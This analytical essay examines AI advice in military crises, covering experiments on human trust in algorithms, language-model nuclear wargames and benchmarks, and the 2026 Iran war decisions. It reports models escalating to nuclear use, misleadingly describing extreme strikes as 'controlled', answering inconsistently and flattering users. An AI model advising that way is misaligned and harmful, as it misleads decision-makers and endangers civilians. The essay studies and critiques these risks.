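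Skill might also explain the gap. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to lean on an adviser. But the gap remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, although five practice rounds measure it only roughly. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, by which time AI tools were much more familiar.

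### Targets from a machine and from an officer

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel had to decide whether to attack. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system, including its interface, for the experiments. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians.

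Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

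According to one reader's summary below Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. Paul Slovic and colleagues similarly found in their surveys that people with more punitive attitudes were more likely to support nuclear strikes. People's willingness to accept a target recommended by a machine may therefore depend partly on how much they want to attack.

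"Aversion" may be too strong a word for the main result. Participants treated similar information differently depending on its source, but this comparison alone cannot show whether they trusted the machine too little or the officers too much. A lower approval rate is a mistake only if the refused strikes were justified.

Explanations, the proposed remedy, have the same problem. They are useful if they help people separate good recommendations from bad ones, but they could also make all recommendations more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The kind of detail also matters. In the Gulf of Tonkin case, officials needed to know the time on the original message. A fluent account of why analysts believed the translation would probably just have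 reassured them.

In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to play the gunner of a remote weapon that protected a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones significantly changed how often cadets made the correct choice.

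The cadets did need help, because in one set of clips they chose correctly much less often when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, meaning they shot people who posed no threat. They may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that some would be wrong, or because they could see the person for themselves. With only 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

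### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had authority to defend the ship, and he fired about seven minutes after the plane took off.

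Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and trusted its own mistaken judgment. The Navy's investigation described something closer to misreading. The recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The large screens in the command center did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from smaller displays and call it out. One operator also attributed to the airliner a military signal that had probably come from another aircraft at the airport.

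Someone who reports a descent while the display shows a climb thinks they are repeating the machine's information, not overruling it, and the captain cannot easily tell that the report contradicts the display. The Vincennes crew expected an attack and saw one despite having good data, just as crews in the Gulf of Tonkin had seen one in bad data. Better sensors would not have prevented the mistake on the Vincennes. A display that put the word "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol might have, because it would have given a frightened person one less step to get wrong.

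### How much control the machine has

People may accept an AI system as an assistant but find the same system alarming as a commander. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the services choose their generals and admirals from officers like these. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against a powerful enemy.

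Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people judge them all together. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a zero-to-one scale.

The officers' average trust was 0.68 when the system shared control with a person and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest, and fell to 0.47 at the highest number of civilian deaths. The officers also preferred some regulation to none. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made little difference to them, so competition with an adversary did not seem to lower their standards.

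Lushenko presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions and argues that such attitudes carry over between the battlefield and the war room. That is a large inference, because the scenario described a technology used by Army forces rather than an adviser in a meeting. The officers also knew how many people the system had killed and saved, which nobody knows when deciding whether to follow its advice. They only stated how much they trusted the system, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

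Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran simulations that recorded how professionals acted. The university's Wilder School describes one in which almost 700 emergency and security professionals from four countries dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. One group faced human hackers, another faced hackers who used AI as a tool, and a third learned that a strategic AI program was running the whole operation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) writes that the participants came from across the United States, so the two accounts may cover different parts of the sample.

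People who faced the AI-run operation hesitated more, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education helped them when hackers merely used AI, but not when AI was in charge. *Bolts from the blue*, another study by Whyte that the VCU Wilder School describes, used two simulations with military and policy professionals to compare no AI, AI that supported decisions and AI with the authority to make them. Giving AI that authority again made people hesitate.

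In the election simulation, a small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession behaved very differently from the other participants, taking risks and acting against their training. Whyte considers this the most worrying result. It is also one of the less certain, because the researchers could not randomly assign that belief. People who expect machines to replace them may differ from their colleagues in other ways that make them reckless.

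In the election simulation, the AI belonged to the attacker and gave the participants no advice, so their hesitation was not algorithm aversion. Asking for more intelligence about an unfamiliar opponent is often sensible, but it uses up decision time. An enemy's AI does not always make people more careful. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) cites an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which an adversary's weapon accidentally killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate when the weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved.

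### An AI assistant in a Taiwan crisis

For the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh ran a scenario of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and the region. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table before relying on it.

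AI gave the group more to discuss here, though officials often promote it as a way to decide faster. When the scenario suggested that China had taken people out of its decisions, the experts could not tell whether a move reflected a human intention, a machine's design or a malfunction. They also considered that a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest might push Congress to demand a tougher response before anyone could debunk the video.

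The participants thought an assistant could improve a discussion, for example by attacking the group's preferred plan or checking for missed alternatives. That could help with the groupthink Irving Janis described. But if people thought the system knew everything, they might converge on its view instead. One expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the departments with the most money would probably build the best systems, which could give the Pentagon even more influence over a crisis. Alexander George's system of multiple advocacy was meant to correct this sort of imbalance.

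The workshop had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI slows decisions in general. The assistant was also imaginary, and the experts lost nothing by asking questions about it. They still asked the right questions, which officials might have time to ask during a blockade that lasts for weeks but not in a ten-minute nuclear conference. In that case, officials would need to know the system's strengths and weaknesses beforehand, which is why Chivvis and Kavanagh strongly emphasize training.

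### Distrust in experiments and rubber-stamping in war

The experiments seem hard to reconcile with the testimony about 20-second approvals, which may be partly because the testimony was misleading. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. Even if the reports were right, the experiments would not contradict them, because the conditions were so different.

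The first difference is whether people can check the advice. The West Point cadets had a picture, and the Australian cadets could watch the stranger approach. An officer reviewing a suspected militant usually has only a file, much of which may have been compiled by the system that gave the advice. To check it, the officer has to find other evidence, which takes far longer than looking at a picture.

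Higher stakes should make people more careful, as they did in the Israeli experiments when more civilians were at risk. But the stakes alone can't explain the testimony from Gaza, where real people died. Commanders' rules may have mattered more. Two officers alleged that early in the war the rules permitted strikes on junior militants that would kill 15 or 20 civilians. Under such a rule, a reviewer may feel that someone else has already made the moral decision.

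Workload limits how carefully even a skeptical reviewer can check a machine's recommendations. The former head of the Israeli military said that one system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021. Reviewing that many would take almost 17 hours at ten minutes each, or about half an hour at 20 seconds each. Demand for targets also grows as a war goes on. A former senior military official said in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that after about two weeks a force is working through its prepared target list and starts "demanding targets".

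Repetition probably also reduces attention. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Intelligence officers described an internal assessment that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. If that is roughly right, a reviewer could see many correct cases in a row and gradually stop looking for errors, a habit that ten pictures in a survey are too few to produce.

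A reviewer can also approve a recommendation without trusting it, because a superior wants speed or the procedure treats the machine's score as sufficient. Kahn and colleagues point out that an order to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants would be a failure of the organization, not a bias in the operator. Legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo likewise warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that speed and system errors, as well as cognitive bias, can distort human oversight. Training officers to be skeptical would do little to fix problems caused by orders or quotas.

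Given these differences, the same person could plausibly distrust a machine in an experiment and approve its targets with little scrutiny in a long war. None of these experiments tested that directly. A direct test would have to vary the number of recommendations per hour, follow the same reviewers for weeks, and include occasional errors that the reviewers could catch.

Officers' aversion to algorithms would do little to limit strikes if an AI system proposed far more targets than human analysts did. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the human list and only half of the machine's, they would approve 90 strikes from the human list and 9,125 from the machine's.

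### The president's position

The studies in this section tested cadets, soldiers, officers, security professionals and members of the public, but no heads of state. The European Leadership Network (2026) has built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. This is closer to the situation a president would face, but the participants came from the organization's network of younger specialists.

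The results suggest that a president should be more likely to distrust a machine's advice to start a war because such decisions are rare and the stakes are enormous. But the president usually cannot check the underlying evidence and may have very little time, which should encourage acceptance. These experiments cannot show which would matter more.

The wording of a briefing could matter too, because the Israeli participants approved more strikes when they thought the information came from people. A president may respond differently to "our analysts believe" than to "the software estimates". This supports Shanahan's call for disclosure, but disclosure does harm if it makes a president discount correct information.

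The West Point cadets paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was human. This suggests a better form of disclosure: a briefer could tell the president the system's track record or, for a nuclear attack, that no such record exists.

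## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

The West Point experiment used machine advice fixed in advance to test how cadets would respond. Other researchers have studied the advice itself by giving crisis scenarios to language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and write their own answers.

Some leaders already ask language models about policy. Hohmann's *Trump and AI* quotes an AFP report on accounts of a December 2025 Oval Office meeting where Donald Trump reportedly spent hours using Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok. Trump is said to have asked how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok to have answered that many would welcome Maduro's downfall. American forces seized Maduro weeks later, though no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has been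 more open about using AI. He answered critics of a cabinet invitation by posting that he had checked with Google's Gemini, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed test so far, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a stronger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

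On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without any ranking. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Nikita Khrushchev was in a similar position in 1962, when his generals shot down an American plane without his approval.

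Payne reports the results as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers out of 14 because each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 (86%) | 11 (79%) | 9 (64%) |
| Threat of strategic strikes or above | 9 (64%) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |
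| Full strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |

Of the 42 sides, 32 reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use, so at least 16 of the 21 games did too. Some of those sides may have threatened a strategic strike without firing a smaller weapon first. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 percent of games, and news reports that gave this figure as the share of games in which models used nuclear weapons misread the study. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule, though the actions it had picked were already extreme.

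In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, not even the minimal concession. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating move they made was a return to the starting position. They never made an offer like John Kennedy's secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis. This may be the most useful finding for a president's staff, because they would find it harder to notice that an option was missing than that a recommendation was reckless.

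### What deadlines did

Nine games had no stated deadline, and the scenario set one in the other twelve. GPT-5.2's play differed the most between the two settings. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one, while Claude's record fell from six wins in six games to two in six.

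In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a wide nuclear campaign on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that this was a "controlled but decisive matching move" and that the strikes would be "strictly limited to military targets". A president who read only that summary could easily mistake the campaign for the moderate option.

The deadlines probably mattered, but Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate their effect from that of other features of the scenarios. The games with deadlines also had different plots, including threats to a regime's survival, and a side that was behind when time ran out had lost for good. A real president who lets a deadline pass usually still has something to protect. A fairer comparison would run the same scenario with and without the time limit.

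These games also differ greatly from advising a president. The models commanded a state in a contest that one side had to win, and no people played the same games for comparison. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' best models. The finding that these models could reason their way to nuclear use is a reason to test any system before officials rely on it, but the study does not show how often one would recommend nuclear use to a president who had asked for options.

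### From wargames to benchmarks

Payne's results are consistent with earlier studies. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. Both studies tested early systems, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

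The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, then tested models more broadly. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes a benchmark, or standard test, of 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs designed by international relations scholars. Some widely used models recommended escalation much more often than others. All the models were more likely to recommend it for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia or China. CSIS calls this a bias and attributes it to the models' training text. It might be a bias, but countries with different forces and allies could also have good reasons to act differently. The models also strongly preferred cooperation in general, so they were not simply hawkish.

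Several of the same researchers later worked with the company Scale AI on *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test about nuclear weapons alone. It includes 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers changed which country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

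The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 percent, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58 percent, and neither fact would be visible in an average. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The added sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models.

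The instability of the answers is more worrying than any of these rates. When the researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A president who asks once sees one confident recommendation and can't tell that asking again might have produced a different one. Human advisers also change their minds, as McGeorge Bundy did overnight in 1962, but the president can ask them why.

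Even this benchmark, published in August 2026, used models from before mid-2026, and the leading American developers have since replaced those with far more capable ones. The newer models might be more consistent or more cautious, but the older results cannot show whether they are.

### Which facts move a model toward war

Benchmarks record what a model recommends but don't isolate the facts that led to the recommendation. To identify those facts, Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used the same kind of conjoint experiment that Paul Lushenko ran with American officers. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated from 0 to 100 whether to order an invasion or other intervention within a month. The five scenarios resembled wars such as Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. Each contained seven facts with two possible values apiece, giving 2⁷ = 128 combinations per scenario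 and 640 in total. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4o-mini.

The average score was 35. The table shows how much each change moved it.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Public support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| Foreign condemnation becomes universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
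| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |

The seventh fact, whether the chance to act was about to disappear, barely affected the score. If the effects add up, the four drawbacks lower the score by about 29 points, while public support and likely victory raise it by about 48. A popular war that the model expects to win would therefore score higher than an unpopular, risky one, even if all four drawbacks were far greater.

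Chupilkin is concerned that civilian deaths mattered least among the costs. That is a fair worry, but the ranking depends partly on the values in the table. The chance of victory more than doubled, from poor to good, while civilian deaths could rise from 5,000 to 10,000, both terrible numbers. An increase from 100 to 100,000 might have had a much larger effect.

Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly responded to the same two facts, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell when victory became more likely. The models' average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two departments with identical intelligence could receive opposite advice because they had bought different software. All these models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

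### How much depends on the question

The language of a question can affect a model's advice as much as the facts in it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise an imaginary country in the last round of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory and nobody could retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

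In one version of the simulated crisis, the country was already winning easily, so a nuclear strike was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of runs when the instructions were in English, but in none when they were in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of runs in English and 13 percent in Japanese. In Japanese, Claude often wrote about the moral cost of killing millions, although the instructions did not mention it. Five other models launched most of the time in every language.

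Touchent got an even bigger effect from a smaller change, adding a sentence to the English version that told Claude to do all its analysis in English. Launches rose from 40 percent to 93 percent. When the sentence asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the launch rate was 37 percent. An official writing instructions for a government system could add such a sentence for tidiness without suspecting that it would affect the advice.

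Touchent deliberately left morality out of the task by presenting it as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launch rates are therefore poor estimates of how often models would advise a president to launch, but the differences between versions are good evidence of how easily the advice can change.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which allows a rough comparison of how one model behaved in different settings.

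| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state in a long crisis | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state against a time limit | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | Help a country win when nobody can retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

These numbers measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Even so, they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either cautious or aggressive. Anyone buying such a system for the NSC would need to test it on the questions NSC staff ask.

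### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In Time's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that a model can repeat leaders' assumptions back to them while appearing objective. Presidents have always had to guard against advisers who tell them what they want to hear. They know that an adviser has ambitions and opinions, but may forget that a chatbot's answer depends on how the question is worded.

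Trump's reported question about how people would react to Maduro's capture shows how this could happen. Even an accurate answer would reveal little about who would govern afterward or whether the raid was wise. If a president then tells the cabinet that the AI predicts a warm welcome, the answer sounds like independent support for the plan.

Yarhi-Milo also worries about software that combines many judgments into one. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, although they had seen largely the same evidence. Yarhi-Milo imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 percent, which looks precise but hides their disagreement. Four advisers who all say 60 percent have the same average as two who say 30 and two who say 90, but only the second group gives the president an obvious reason to ask what one side has missed.

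If the CIA, the State Department and the military all use the same few models, their reports may agree because they share a source, which Yarhi-Milo calls "synthetic consensus". A similar problem occurred in June 1980, when one faulty chip caused two screens to show false attacks.

In one reported case, a chatbot's mistake gained authority as it moved up the chain of command. According to Yarhi-Milo's article, a military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear materials. American aircraft were reportedly in the air to intercept the ship before anyone caught the error. In October 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress cited reporting on the incident when they demanded that Trump preserve his exchanges with chatbots. The published details do not show whether the analyst already suspected the ship, so this may have been an ordinary error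 rather than a case of the chatbot flattering the analyst.

None of the crisis studies measured flattery directly. Jensen and colleagues came close by including an official's opinion in their questions on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons, but they had no versions without an opinion for comparison. Researchers could test for flattery by giving a model the same crisis twice, once from a president who favors a strike and once from a president who opposes it. Any difference in the model's estimate of what the strike would achieve would suggest flattery, since the president's preference does not change how many missiles the bombs would destroy.

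### Synthetic foresight

A model can also mislead a president who has no strong view. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, distinguishes forecasting from foresight. A forecast estimates how likely something is, while foresight means imagining a range of possible events, including unlikely ones, so that people are better prepared for surprises. Generative AI can write an imagined scenario so detailed and fluent that readers mistake it for a forecast, a result Johnson calls synthetic foresight.

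Johnson describes three ways this could make a crisis worse. If a model keeps producing scenarios in which China answers American naval movements with nuclear weapons, planners may get used to the idea and prepare for it, however unlikely it is. A model may also classify an ambiguous act as clearly hostile. In 2025, for example, Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts recognized this as restraint, but software might have recorded only an attack. Finally, if one side raises its alert level because of a predicted attack, the other may respond in kind and make the prediction come true.

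Detail makes a scenario persuasive even when it is unlikely. Suppose a model describes a path to nuclear war in five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of following from the last. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A sixth step would make the story feel more complete but lower its probability. The other 83 percent covers many different outcomes, most of which nobody has described.

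Slovic and Lin (2026) write in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis, as the flood of messages did in 1914.

Johnson's argument is plausible but mostly untested. It rests partly on fictional crises written with the help of chatbots, which can illustrate a danger but don't show how common it is. Johnson also suggests that models may lean toward escalation because scholars write more about wars than about crises that ended quietly. The benchmarks only partly support this, since CSIS found that models generally preferred cooperation. Staff could also use the same software to write ten scenarios instead of one and, if they had time to read them all, this would help with the problem Johnson describes.

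### A dissenter with no career to lose

The case for asking a model is strongest when officials keep their doubts to themselves, as most of those with doubts about the Gulf of Tonkin did in 1964, because a model doesn't risk a promotion by disagreeing. Yarhi-Milo wants the model to act as a "benevolent antagonist" that looks for the best competing explanation, separates facts from guesses and shows where the evidence is weak. This could also counter groupthink, if the group did not simply adopt the model's view.

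An article in Lawfare goes further and assumes that a president will eventually use such a system. It argues that AI would surely have improved the intelligence in the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops. "Surely" is too strong, because software could not have counted soldiers whom no source had reported. It might, however, have prompted analysts to ask what the short-range rocket launcher in the American photographs was for, and whether nuclear warheads for it were already on the island.

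The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes how the foundation's Alex de Waal asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president. The memo was to set out the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack on Iran that started with killing its supreme leader, including how Iran might retaliate. Claude was to use only public material available by February 26, 2026, two days before the war began.

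Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It put the chance of a quick collapse of the Iranian government at 10 to 15 percent, a long regional war at 40 to 50 percent, and a stalemate that left hardliners in control at 35 to 45 percent. It described a deal with parts of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, as only speculative. The memo predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went. It also warned that Israel and the United States would disagree about targets and how the war should end, and recommended considering alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions first.

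This memo is clear and useful, and many presidents have gone to war with less in writing. But de Waal wrote the request after the war had begun, so hindsight could have affected the result. The request described the opening of the attack and asked specifically about Iranian retaliation. De Waal confirmed that every source was dated February 26 or earlier, but this doesn't rule out that the model learned about later events in training, or that those events influenced which old articles a search returned first. A model with information about the course of the war could have cited only the early warnings that turned out to be right.

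However, the warning about Hormuz did not require hindsight. Iran had threatened for years to close the strait, and any competent regional specialist would have raised the risk. The memo therefore gave the president little that the government's own experts could not have provided.

The wording of the request is a bigger problem for the idea of using a model as a dissenter. De Waal asked for scenarios and risks, which partly explains why the memo was full of risks. A president who asked for the best case for joining Israel might have received an equally fluent memo in favor. There was also only one memo, and Jensen and colleagues found that models often answer the same question differently when asked again.

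A better test would use a model whose training ended before the crisis and which had no internet access, and would run the same neutral request many times. It would also have to include crises that never became wars, because a system that always predicts disaster will be right whenever one happens. White House staff could run a simpler version before a meeting by asking for the strongest case on each side, repeating both requests several times, and giving the president the range of answers and the exact questions.

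## The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and in early December the war still had no clear end. People who ask whether AI led the United States into the war often confuse the decision to attack with the choice of targets. Donald Trump spent about two and a half weeks in February deciding whether to attack. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), the U.S. military command for the Middle East, chose most of the targets and relied heavily on software to do so.

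### Meetings in the Situation Room

On February 11, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spent an hour in the White House Situation Room arguing for a joint war. According to the Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a New York Times account based on anonymous interviews, seven senior Americans attended with Trump. They included Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary; General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; John Ratcliffe, the CIA director; and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and national security adviser. The White House kept the group small to prevent leaks, and other cabinet secretaries did not know about the meeting. Vice President JD Vance was in Azerbaijan and could not get back in time.

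Netanyahu's team said victory was nearly certain and that bombing would destroy Iran's ballistic missile program within weeks. They said it would also leave the government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. They predicted that street protests would resume and, with help from Israeli intelligence, might bring the government down. They also played a short video of people who could lead the country afterward. When the Americans asked about risks, Netanyahu answered that waiting was riskier, because Iran would use the time to build missiles and protect its nuclear program. After the presentation, Trump said, "Sounds good to me."

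American analysts checked these claims overnight. The next day they presented the plan in four parts: killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei; crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors; a popular uprising; and a new secular government. They judged the first two achievable and the other two detached from reality. Ratcliffe called the regime-change scenarios "farcical" in front of Trump, and Rubio agreed in cruder terms.

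Assessing the plan's four parts separately was useful because a single verdict would have hidden how different they were. But even this skeptical assessment now looks too optimistic about the second part, because Iran closed the strait and was still attacking ships and American forces nine months later.

The meetings continued until February 26. Vance was the most opposed to a full-scale war, but after losing the argument he urged the others to "go big and go fast", according to The Irish Times' *US attack on Iran shows Donald Trump's preference for instinct over strategy*. Caine warned Trump to expect casualties and possible munitions shortages. By the first account, everyone except Vance deferred to Trump's instincts, so Caine described the risks and left the choice to him. That is a defensible way for a general to treat an elected president, but Trump was confident that the war would be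 quick, and a president who expects a short war can easily accept a list of risks that comes without a recommendation.

Trump also received a more direct warning days before the attack, when he asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, whether it was the right move. According to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, she told him that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran would probably move to close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces and allies. Claude's memo for the World Peace Foundation made much the same prediction about Hormuz, but Trump had already received it from Gabbard.

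Rubio doubted that Iran would agree to a deal but preferred continued economic pressure to a full-scale war, so at least one alternative had a senior supporter. By August, Trump was relying mainly on sanctions and a naval blockade, which was fairly close to what Rubio had originally wanted.

Trump's decision time is hard to measure because the administration gave conflicting reasons for attacking when it did. Rubio said that Israel was about to act and that the United States had to join before Iran retaliated against American bases. A day later, Trump said he had thought Iran would attack first and that he "might've forced Israel's hand". The White House press secretary then attributed the decision to Trump's "good feeling" about Iranian intentions. Whichever explanation is right, the advisers had days to argue about the decision. Those who objected had changed very little by the end, whereas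 Kennedy's advisers moved from an air strike to a blockade in less time in 1962.

### A smaller National Security Council

Trump had cut the NSC staff heavily before the war. The Irish Times puts the reduction at two-thirds or more. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), relaying a CNN investigation, says the staff shrank from about 200 people to fewer than half that, which is compatible with the Irish Times figure. Three of CNN's sources thought the cuts were partly due to pressure from Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who claimed the council was full of disloyal people.

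Trump has made clear that the NSC staff should carry out his decisions, not generate options. Small meetings also leak less. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, conversations from the Situation Room sometimes appeared on news sites before the meetings had finished, which would be a serious problem when planning a surprise attack. Obama's staff also complained of "death by Situation Room meeting". Two former officials who spoke to CNN accepted that a small council can avoid bureaucracy and act faster in a crisis. Trump's supporters see the complaints about planning as an attempt to stop him governing in his own way, and they point out that one of the first strikes killed Khamenei.

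Trump's recent record probably strengthened his confidence in this method. American bombers had struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and American forces had seized Venezuela's president in January 2026. But the bombers hit a few remote targets after months of preparation, and the Venezuela operation left most of the government in place. A larger NSC staff might have explained to Trump why neither operation was a good guide to a war with Iran.

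The former officials blame the small staff for several failures. They told CNN that military planners were left out of the prewar discussions and then suddenly had to move forces to the Middle East. They believe a broader council could have coordinated with Gulf allies, prepared for Iran's response and studied the threat to Hormuz more closely. The government also told Americans to leave the region only after the fighting was well under way, which left thousands stranded.

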